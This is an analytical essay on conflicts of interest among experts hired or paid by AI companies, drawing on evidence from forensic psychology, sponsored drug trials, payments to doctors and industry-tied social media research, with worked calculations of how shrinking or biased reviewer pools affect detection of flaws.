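Before they were hired, Imas, Jones and Korinek had all published research on the economic benefits that highly advanced AI might bring. If they write optimistic papers at Google and Anthropic, that won't prove their employers changed their views, because the companies may have hired them for work they already liked. Such selection can tilt public debate even if every economist says what she would have said anyway, because the optimists now have better data, more computing power and a company's press office.

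### What formal leave preserves

Imas, Jones, Korinek and Tsimerman are on leave from their universities, as is OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University. Leave normally keeps a professor's post open for an agreed time.

Being able to return to a tenured job gives a professor some independence from the AI company that employs her. She has much less to lose than an employee who gave up her post to join, so she can more easily quarrel with the company, or quit if it asks her to sign something misleading. If she does return, her students and any public body that consults her can benefit from what she learned.

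While she is away, however, leave does little to meet the four conditions of independence. The company pays her, possibly partly in stock. It chose her and can dismiss her. She probably sees far more than any outsider, but the company decides how much of it she may publish. Her university title changes none of this, though it may lead readers to think she is speaking as an outsider. Tiku notes that a company that hires an academic gets someone who retains "some of the authority of an outside expert".

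In July 2026 Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while on leave from Stanford and working for Anthropic. Anthropic said he serves as an independent expert, but he isn't independent in the sense used here, because his employer has a large financial interest in what the government does about AI. He may well still give the Federal Reserve the same advice he would have given a year earlier, and the task force may be better for having a member who has seen a company's data.

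It is unclear whether professors on leave will return. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who went to AI companies on leave to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up the companies' resources and go back to working with students who have little equipment. Older data offer weaker support for his view. About 70% of the AI researchers who left academia remained in industry over the following five years, but that figure includes people who had resigned or just finished a PhD. The rate of return should be higher among professors with a post waiting for them.

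Students may lose out even if the professor comes back. A PhD takes about five years, so a two-year absence covers much of it, and a university that is holding the post open may delay hiring a replacement. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research group often let established academics keep a part-time university position, in which they went on teaching and supervising. Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer. A part-time post is better for students than full leave, but it probably makes it harder to tell whether someone is speaking as a professor or as a company employee.

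### What employees may publish

If professors could publish freely after joining a company, the public would lose much less when they left universities. The most direct evidence that some can't comes from Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, who told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He compared their position to that of a climate researcher at Exxon. He did not blame the companies, which he said are "not in the business of truth-telling", but he thought society was losing something.

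Carson did not name the firms or say how many papers he had seen, and a company can have legitimate reasons to hold a paper back, such as weak evidence or a trade secret. But he has no obvious motive to make AI companies look bad, since he chairs a super PAC (a political fundraising group) that Anthropic and employees of leading AI firms support. His account shows that the problem probably exists, but not how common it is. The 65% fall in papers doesn't show how common it is either, because a company that assigns people to build products will get fewer papers from them even if it blocks none.

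The companies answer that they publish bad news as well as good. Tiku reports that Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, said in May 2026 that its research gives the public better information, including when the results reflect badly on AI. A Google spokesperson said that decision makers need more research and data. *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a feature about an Anthropic research team, describes colleagues who are comfortable disagreeing and insist that they only report what they see in the data. One of them, Saffron Huang, founded a nonprofit in London before joining Anthropic in 2024.

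GDPval gives the companies' answer some support, since OpenAI published it even though a rival's model came first. That result was commercially embarrassing for OpenAI, but it did not reflect badly on AI in general. A harder test would be whether a company publishes its own finding that its product is putting people out of work or making them worse at their jobs.

Even a good list of a company's unfavourable publications would not show whether it withholds other unfavourable findings, because outsiders can't see what it did not publish. Suppose a company's economists finish ten studies, and five suggest that AI helps workers while five suggest that it harms them. The company publishes all five favourable studies and two of the others. It can truthfully point to two unfavourable papers, and all seven papers may be accurate. But 71% of the published studies are favourable, compared with 50%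 of those completed. To detect this, outsiders would need a list of the studies that the company began.

The choice of data can also mislead, even when no one blocks anything. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. She told Tiku that such data can't show whether an outsourced worker is about to lose her job to an AI agent. To learn that, one would have to watch her employer redesign its work. Companies have plenty of usage data and can release it quickly, so it may crowd out evidence that would answer the question better.

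Company research also gets a lot of attention. On the day the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, Google released a report finding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them. Major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines. When fewer independent economists know the subject, reporters have fewer people to call before they publish such a conclusion.

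### How much a smaller pool matters

A simple calculation helps to show when the loss of experts does the most damage. Suppose that an AI company makes a claim with a flaw in it, and that 40 specialists outside the company examine it. Each has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, whatever the others do. The chance that all 40 miss it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 1.5%, so at least one of them finds it 98.5% of the time. In general, with *n* specialists who each have a chance *p*:

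chance that at least one finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 25 of the 40 become unavailable, because they work for the company or have signed contracts that keep them quiet, the remaining 15 find the flaw 79.4% of the time. The pool shrinks by more than 60%, but the chance of finding the flaw falls by only 19 percentage points, because most of the 40 were duplicating one another's work.

The calculation overstates the chance of finding the flaw because it assumes that the specialists' mistakes are unrelated. The specialists may have trained in the same few departments, use the same test data and share assumptions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot they all share, in which case nobody finds it. All 40 specialists together would then find the flaw only 69% of the time, less often than 15 specialists with unrelated mistakes. Recruiting more people with the same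 blind spot could never raise the figure above 70%.

A more varied pool would help. If 20 specialists come from two schools of thought, ten from each, and each school has an independent 30% chance of a blind spot, they find the flaw 70.4% of the time, slightly more often than 40 specialists who all think alike.

The answer changes if the flaw is hard to find. The table shows the same calculation for a flaw that each specialist has a 1% chance of spotting.

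| Specialists available | Chance each finds the flaw | Found, with unrelated mistakes | Found, with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| 15 | 10% | 79.4% | 55.6% |
| 40 | 1% | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| 15 | 1% | 14.0% | 9.8% |

Losing 25 specialists cuts the chance of detecting the subtle flaw by more than half, from 33.1% to 14.0%, while a shared blind spot cuts it by less than a third. Each specialist matters because few others are likely to catch the same flaw. An invented citation in a medical answer is an easy flaw, since anyone who looks it up will discover that it doesn't exist. A wrong assumption deep in a forecast of AI's effect on wages is more like the subtle kind, and companies have been hiring the economists most likely to spot it.

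Companies also choose whom they recruit. If they take the ablest 25 and leave behind 15 who each have a 5% chance of finding the easier flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it falls to 53.7%, about the same as if the original 15 had shared a blind spot. The data up to 2021 suggest that companies did not usually take the ablest, since the researchers who left had published less than those who moved within academia. The best-known hires of 2026 are closer to the case in which companies take the ablest.

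These figures all assume that a specialist who finds a flaw will report it. One who keeps quiet, perhaps because she hopes to work for the company one day, lowers the odds that the flaw is reported just as much as one who has left.

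## Whether payment changes an expert's judgement

An expert who stays outside the AI companies and feels free to speak may still judge a model too kindly because its maker pays her. The best evidence on this comes from forensic science and medicine, where researchers have compared experts or studies that differ mainly in who pays.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

In 2013, about twenty American states let courts confine a sex offender after his sentence if he seemed likely to offend again. These cases often depend on competing testimony from each side's psychologist, and the experts' scores tend to favour the side that hired them. We can't tell why from court records, because lawyers may simply choose experts who already agree with them, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*.

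In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They randomly led some to believe they worked for the defence and others to believe they worked for the prosecution, so lawyers could not choose which experts worked for their side.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes the deception. The experts got two days of free training in two common scoring tools, and in return agreed to come back a few weeks later to score real files for $400. Before they started, each met a retired lawyer who pretended to work for their side. When he played a defence lawyer, he might say that not every sex offender poses a high risk. In both roles, he hinted at more paid work. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to Pacific Standard's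 *Bias in the Court*, and only four of the experts guessed it was a trick.

One tool, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits. The expert gives 20 items a score of 0, 1 or 2, and has to decide such things as whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on recorded facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions. The experts' side made more difference to the PCL-R scores:

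| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | 40 | 12 |
| Gap between the two sides | About 3 points on average in each of the three main cases | Statistically significant in one case out of four |
| Pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored higher by more than two standard errors | 29% | 18–20% |

On the PCL-R, two standard errors is about six points. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that ordinary scoring error should make the prosecution expert's score that much higher than the opposing expert's in fewer than 3% of pairs. A score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign of danger, so six points can matter a great deal to an offender.

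The most likely reason for the difference between the tools is that the PCL-R relies more on the scorer's judgement. Two careful scorers can disagree about how charming someone is, while a previous conviction can be checked in the file.

The largest gap between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. That is a large effect, but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports that in one case, prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34.

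The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of money. Both sides paid the same, so the gap in scores could come from the lawyer's remarks, from loyalty to a team or from the hope of more work. It also had no neutral group, so the results don't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. But 15 minutes with a lawyer is a weak influence compared with the weeks or months of contact in many real cases.

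Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous summary of a child abuse case, with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly. But participants on the defence side relied more on evidence against the child than those on the victim's side did, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, which was only just statistically significant. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier team that found an allegiance effect using similar letters, and another that used the same materials as that team and did not. Over half of the German participants were students, and participants received only a €5 or €7 voucher, so the American experiment is probably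 a better guide to what practising experts do for a real fee.

Random assignment also leaves out experts' choice of clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would work on death penalty cases. Of these, 140 would work for anyone, 42 would refuse all such cases, and 18 would work for the defence but not for the prosecution. The last group opposed the death penalty most strongly. If experts choose AI work in a similar way, doctors who agree to assess a company's chatbot will on average like the technology more than those who refuse.

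### The same drugs with different sponsors

Selection also makes drug trials hard to compare. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials*, which covers 2019 to 2022, reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. But companies may pay the whole cost of a trial when they are surest that the drug works, so the gap may partly reflect which trials they chose to fund fully.

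*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom's main sample contains 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo show how her comparison works. When paroxetine's maker was a sponsor, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on the placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. When it wasn't, 25% improved on the drug and 23% on the placebo, a difference of 2 points. Subtracting 2 from 16 gives a sponsorship effect of 14 points for this pair of treatments.

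To combine all the pairs, Oostrom used a regression that can be written roughly as:

efficacy = *β* × sponsored + a constant for each drug in each pair + controls + error

Here "efficacy" is the drug's advantage over the placebo, or over the weakest drug in the trial if there was no placebo. "Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as employing one of the trial's authors, and 0 otherwise. Because each drug in each pair has its own constant, *β* measures only how efficacy changes when the sponsor changes. *β* was 0.17 standard deviations, about half of the average advantage of 0.35. The effect fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, and it wasn't statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

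Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from results going unpublished. Sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, while for other trials the result made little difference. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the effect by 20%. But her sample had results for only about one in four (23%) of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each unpublished trial in her data stands for four, the effect falls by about 50%. If instead three trials are missing for every trial in her data, published or not, and they resemble the known unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%. These are rough estimates with large margins of error. Measurable differences in trial design, such as dose and length, explained about 4% of the effect, though that figure is also very uncertain.

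The effect was also much smaller in trials published after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require trials to be registered in advance, falling from 0.22 standard deviations to about 0.07. Other transparency rules changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Oostrom's findings are weaker evidence of biased judgement than the 49% figure suggests. Depression scales are subjective, so the clinicians who rated patients had plenty of room for interpretation. But the trials were double-blind, so the raters were not supposed to know who was taking the sponsor's drug, and a wish to please the sponsor was unlikely to affect their scores. Most of the distortion probably happened afterwards, when somebody decided which trials to publish. AI companies could distort the evidence in the same way by choosing which of their studies to publish.

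### Results and conclusions in sponsored studies

The funding effect, the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit the company that paid for them, also appears across medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers on drug and device studies. In its pooled analysis, company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

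Sponsored studies were no worse than independent ones at randomising patients or following them up, and were better at blinding, so poor study methods did not explain the gap. A reviewer using a standard checklist would have rated the sponsored studies at least as sound. Oostrom's work suggests reasons for the gap that such a checklist would miss. Companies tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors and to publish the trials that went well. They also funded more effective drugs in the first place, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

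Cochrane's comparison of results with conclusions has more to do with judgement, because researchers writing a conclusion already have their numbers and only have to interpret them, the step that a bias in judgement would affect most. Conclusions were less likely to agree with results in sponsored studies than in independent ones (a risk ratio of 0.83). If the two agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

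*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found a similar split. Studies with industry sponsorship measured smaller benefits than those without it, but 18 of 19 reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 without sponsorship. There were so few studies that chance could explain the difference in conclusions.

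A researcher may also have personal ties to a company that didn't fund the study. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) examined 195 drug trials in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*. Of the 397 lead investigators, 58% had financial ties to the drug industry, and 39% had received fees as advisers or consultants. Trials whose lead investigators had financial ties were more likely to report positive results, as Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) note in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. These investigators are the closest match in medicine to a professor who consults for an AI company, but the study can't show that the ties caused the positive results, because companies may prefer to hire researchers whose trials are already going well.

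### Payments to doctors

Drug companies also pay doctors who then make decisions on their own. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review of research up to July 2016, covered gifts, sales visits and company-funded training. In 15 of its 19 studies, this contact was associated with more prescribing or worse prescribing. None of the studies measured patients' health.

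Sales representatives tend to visit doctors who already prescribe a lot, so simply comparing paid and unpaid doctors can exaggerate the effect of the money. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) instead followed doctors before and after a payment. Paid and unpaid doctors had shown similar trends beforehand, but the paid doctors prescribed more of the company's drug in the months after a payment. Fierce Healthcare puts the rise at about $9 a month on average spending of $238, or just under 4%. It contrasts this with another study's estimate of a 73% increase in statin prescriptions by cardiologists.

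Carey and colleagues found little sign that patients got worse drugs. In three classes of medicine, the payments hardly affected the quality of what doctors prescribed, judging by data on how well each drug works. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had taken money from the makers switched patients to cheaper generics as fast as other doctors did. These findings are reassuring, though they don't directly measure patients' health.

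A likely explanation is that payment tips decisions that were already close. If two antidepressants suit a patient about equally well, a doctor who recently had lunch with a sales representative may choose that representative's drug, but few doctors would refuse a cheaper copy of the same drug because of a lunch. Small shifts are still valuable to a company that sells to millions of patients. If the effect carries over to AI, a professor who once consulted for an AI company for a few weeks might give it the benefit of the doubt on a close question, but she probably wouldn't defend a dangerous model because of that work.

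### How bias works without intent

Otzipka and Volbert describe several ways being hired by one side can affect an expert. Even if she never thinks about money, she may come to feel part of a team and notice evidence that fits the team's case more readily than evidence against it. The thought of money may also make her hesitate to contradict the people who pay her.

Suppose a psychologist working for the prosecution reads that an offender wrote to apologise to his victim. The letter might show remorse, or it might be an attempt to get out of prison early. The lawyer has just been telling her about dangerous men, so she thinks of the second explanation more readily. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information to fit what one already believes. She scores the remorse item 2 when she might have scored it 1. If she does the same on three of the PCL-R's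 20 items, her total rises by three points, as much as the average gap between the two sides in the experiment.

She has not lied or left anything out. Each of the three scores is defensible, so a colleague who checked them one by one might find nothing to correct. She remembers weighing the evidence carefully, and to her that probably feels the same as having been fair.

Murrie and Boccaccini found that the experts knew about allegiance but often had a "blind spot" about their own. Experts in public jobs thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and experienced experts and newcomers each blamed the other group. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* describes the same blind spot among forensic experts more widely, and their reluctance to accept that they need procedures against bias.

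Good character is weak protection against the influence of payment, because even a conscientious person who would refuse a bribe can't resist an influence she hasn't noticed. Murrie said in Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013) that most people in his field try to be objective and take pride in it. His team looked for traits that might identify the susceptible experts, including experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders, and found none. The effect wasn't due to a few grossly biased experts either. A company or regulator that tried to solve the problem by choosing only reviewers of known integrity would therefore have little evidence to guide its choice.

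Asking experts to think harder hasn't worked well. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants set out the evidence in a table and test it against three competing explanations, but the exercise made no significant difference to which evidence participants relied on. Otzipka and Volbert also report that in an earlier experiment, asking people to consider information on both sides did not remove the bias. Hiding the payer's identity or settling the criteria in advance seems more promising, because neither depends on experts noticing their own bias.

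### How far the findings apply to AI

None of these studies tested people who judge AI models, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy. Research on AI does not supply the missing evidence. Bosten and Kleinberg counted company ties in papers on language technology, but say that the effects on the research are still to be determined.

The analogy is closest when a company pays for a verdict on its own model and the criteria are loose. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations typically happen because a company has agreed to them or has commissioned and paid for them. An evaluator who must say whether a model's safeguards are "adequate" has at least as much room for interpretation as a psychologist scoring charm. She may also hope for another contract, as the forensic experts did. In court, a judge can compare two experts with opposite leanings, but the evaluator has no counterpart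 on the other side, and hers may be the only evaluation.

Hiring more paid reviewers would not remove a bias they all share. Suppose a company may release a model if reviewers' scores for its safeguards average at least 70 out of 100. The safeguards deserve 68, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 5. The table shows how often the model would wrongly pass with unbiased reviewers and with reviewers who all score 3 points too high.

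| Number of reviewers | Wrongly passes, unbiased reviewers | Wrongly passes, reviewers 3 points too generous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 58% |
| 3 | 24% | 64% |
| 9 | 12% | 73% |

Adding unbiased reviewers moves the average closer to 68 because their individual mistakes cancel out. If all the reviewers lean the same way, the average settles at 71 and the model passes more often. A larger panel therefore helps only if its members have different ties, or none. The bias in this example is 0.6 standard deviations, less than the largest gap between the two sides in the forensic experiment.

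The analogy also suggests that experts judge more harshly when the client wants to find faults. Some of the forensic experts believed they worked for the prosecution, and their scores were harsher. A contractor hired to make a company's model misbehave is in a similar position, so loyalty to the client should make her look harder for failures. Doctors who grade answers for training are in between, because the company wants to hear about mistakes but also has its own view of what a good answer looks like. A doctor who follows its guidelines for months may come to share that view, for instance about how often a chatbot should send people to a clinic.

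Payment should affect an expert's judgement least when somebody can check the answer. A grader has little room to be generous if a program crashes or a chatbot cites a paper that doesn't exist. But much expert work on AI also involves judgements that are harder to check. A cybersecurity specialist can prove that a model broke into a test network, but then has to decide how worrying that is for real networks. Her fee is more likely to affect the second judgement. Blind grading also offers some protection, and may partly explain why OpenAI's paid experts ranked a rival's model first in GDPval.

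An experiment on experts who grade AI would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give several hundred doctors the same chatbot answers and the same fee, and tell each doctor, at random, that the client was the chatbot's maker, a competitor or a health regulator. The regulator's group would be the neutral comparison that the forensic experiment lacked. Half of each group could judge only whether each answer was safe, while the other half used a detailed rubric. Comparing the halves would show whether tighter criteria reduce the bias. A more ambitious version would change who actually hires and pays the reviewers, as economists did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

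The number of doctors needed depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations, is:

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect as large as 0.85 standard deviations would take only about 22 doctors in each group, while detecting one of 0.2 would take 400. The forensic experiment cost about $40,000 in fees. A data vendor with tens of thousands of contractors could probably find enough doctors among them.

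## How industry funding shapes research on technology

Company money can influence which questions researchers study even if it never changes their answers. The experiments on forensic experts couldn't have detected this, because every expert got the same files. Detecting it requires looking across a whole field at whom companies fund, what those people study and whose work gets attention.

The tobacco industry is the best-documented case. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, recount how cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers in 1954, promising to cooperate with public health experts, and set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986, that body said it had spent over $130 million on research that had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of it was unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers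 usually chose the projects, and they rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Instead, they approved basic research on cancer and studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Historians know the motive because lawsuits exposed the industry's internal documents. Nobody has a comparable archive for technology companies, so researchers have to look for signs of influence in public records.

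### Industry ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to trace researchers' ties to industry. It covers 295 articles about social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, the team looked for years in which that person had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn), received funding from one of them or collaborated with one of their employees. They searched a publication database and the companies' grant and fellowship announcements, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

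The researchers counted a paper as tied if at least one author had such a link within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules: three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. The table compares the ties disclosed in the papers with those the researchers found.

| Tie to one of the four companies | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee is among the authors | 8% |
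| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| The paper mentions a tie anywhere, including in the acknowledgements | 20% |
| Public records show a tie | 49% |

Readers could learn of a tie from only about two in five of the papers that had one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The definition of a tie is broad. Collaboration was the most common kind, so an author may count because she once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher, even if she never took any money. A paper counts if even one of its authors has a tie. Only 21% of the authors had one, but if each paper had four authors drawn at random from this group, 61% of papers would include at least one author with a tie. In an earlier essay, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) guess that most researchers who don't disclose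 a tie think it irrelevant. That seems plausible when the tie is to an old co-author, but less so when it is a recent grant.

A small group of authors accounted for most of the industry ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted how many years each author had received funding from or collaborated with each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. If the 21% with ties had all had the same number of years, the top 10% would have accounted for about 48%. Authors with three or more papers in the sample probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

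Prominent scientists also decide what journals publish. Of the 80 academics who had edited papers in the sample, 34% had a tie, and none of the published papers disclosed an editor's tie. Editors with ties handled papers by their own recent co-authors 11% of the time (only about six papers), which editors without ties never did. Among the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had a recent tie, though they may have told the editors about it privately.

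Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie among the authors, editors or reviewers. This figure is much less certain than the 49%. If each of two anonymous reviewers has a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one has a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. About half of the otherwise independent papers therefore count as tied because of reviewers nobody can identify. The estimate also assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names.

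The count of authors' ties seems too low, however. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with the public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which an editor had company funding. Consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts are even harder to find. Outsiders can't check the classification, because the researchers withheld their data to protect the people in it. They did declare their own ties, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 on which one of them was senior personnel.

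Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as papers without them. Other scientists cited them more, and they appeared more often in policy documents, in the news and on Wikipedia.

The evidence about topics is the most relevant to the tobacco comparison. The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the earlier work they cited. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often involves showing people false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The platform studies are more likely to show that a platform's design causes harm, whereas the headline experiments direct attention to users. There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, but they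 received half as many citations on average.

One would expect this pattern if companies steered research away from their products, but it doesn't prove that they did. Some of the work on platform dynamics concerns the mathematics of networks, which may need less money or interest companies less. The comparison also covers only broad topics, so it can't show whether, within a topic, researchers with industry ties reached conclusions that suited the companies.

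### Meta's 2020 election studies

An observer followed Meta's studies of the 2020 US presidential election for three years and reported publicly on them. This gives an unusual view of what happens inside a collaboration between a company and researchers, which can't be learned by counting the ties between them.

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the algorithm that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that put the newest posts first. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, but users' political polarization did not change significantly. Another experiment cut what Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources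 by about a third. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 23,377 people completed a survey afterwards, and the researchers could rule out effects on their attitudes larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

The academics had the final say over research design, analysis and wording, and they registered their plans in advance. They took no pay from Meta, although the company covered the project's costs. Meta agreed not to approve or block papers on the basis of their findings.

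Meta also kept the raw data, could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features to test. The academics could have seen the data by becoming temporary Meta employees, but they declined in order to stay independent and avoid a financial tie to the company. Instead, they checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it.

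The observer was Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he attended 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but did not think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. He wrote that the academics had been independent, but that it was "independence by permission". In the same commentary, which Times Higher Education quotes, he added that this "is not independent at all".

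Two episodes explain Wagner's concern. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, because another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. Outsiders who don't know what data exist may not know what to ask for.

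In the other episode, Meta's researchers told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to show large effects, and they recommended finishing the papers on those first. This made practical sense because experiments were quicker to analyse than the rest of the project. The academics agreed, so Meta could influence what the public heard first without changing any results. The early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization.

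Meta then gave its own interpretation in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). Clegg, its president of global affairs at the time, wrote that there was "little evidence" that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did. The academics' announcement, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (UT Austin News, 2023), emphasised that algorithms have a tremendous impact on what people see. Both statements fit the data, but the academics' version gives a regulator more reason to care about algorithms.

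### The researchers' defence

The academics' best argument for working with Meta is that they would otherwise have learned much less. Wagner agreed that they could not have run experiments on this scale without the company. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he and several of the researchers said that Meta did not try to influence the research and provided virtually all the data they requested. The network data was evidently an exception.

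Some members of the team had criticised Meta for years. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly when Meta wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, and Meta waited. The two researchers hired their own publicists and refused to meet Meta's. Other researchers can apply to use a de-identified version of the data, so readers don't have to take the results entirely on trust.

A later dispute showed that these precautions had missed 63 emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's ranking algorithm while the experiment was running. The changes were intended to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper on the chronological feed did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found in a separate set of Facebook data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that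 time.

The original paper reported that this kind of content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If it made up 10% of the chronological feed, it would have made up about 5.9% of the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24%, that figure would have been about 7.8% without them. Under the usual algorithm, such content would then have been about 22% less common than in the chronological feed, roughly half the difference the paper reported. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods did not match exactly.

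Andrew Guess, who led the original study, and his colleagues accepted that the algorithm had changed. In a reply summarised by Beckwith (2024) in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, they said the change might affect how far the results applied elsewhere but not whether they were valid. They had always compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time.

Their answer is partly reasonable, since random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those weeks. But most readers wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm normally does, which the experiment could not show. Registering a study in advance commits the researchers to a plan but doesn't stop the company from changing the product during the test. Bagchi and colleagues made their criticism without Meta's involvement, but they too relied on data that Meta had released and had not updated since 2022.

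### Company money in AI research

Studies of AI research have counted industry ties in several ways, all of them incomplete. Bosten and Kleinberg looked at the affiliations printed on 58,687 papers about language technology from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences than at workshops.

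These ties, unlike many in social media research, are easy to see because the company's name is on the paper. A professor with a company grant or consulting contract would not appear in the count. The field's main association does not require authors at its conferences to declare such interests. Affiliations also do not show whether a paper's conclusions favour the company.

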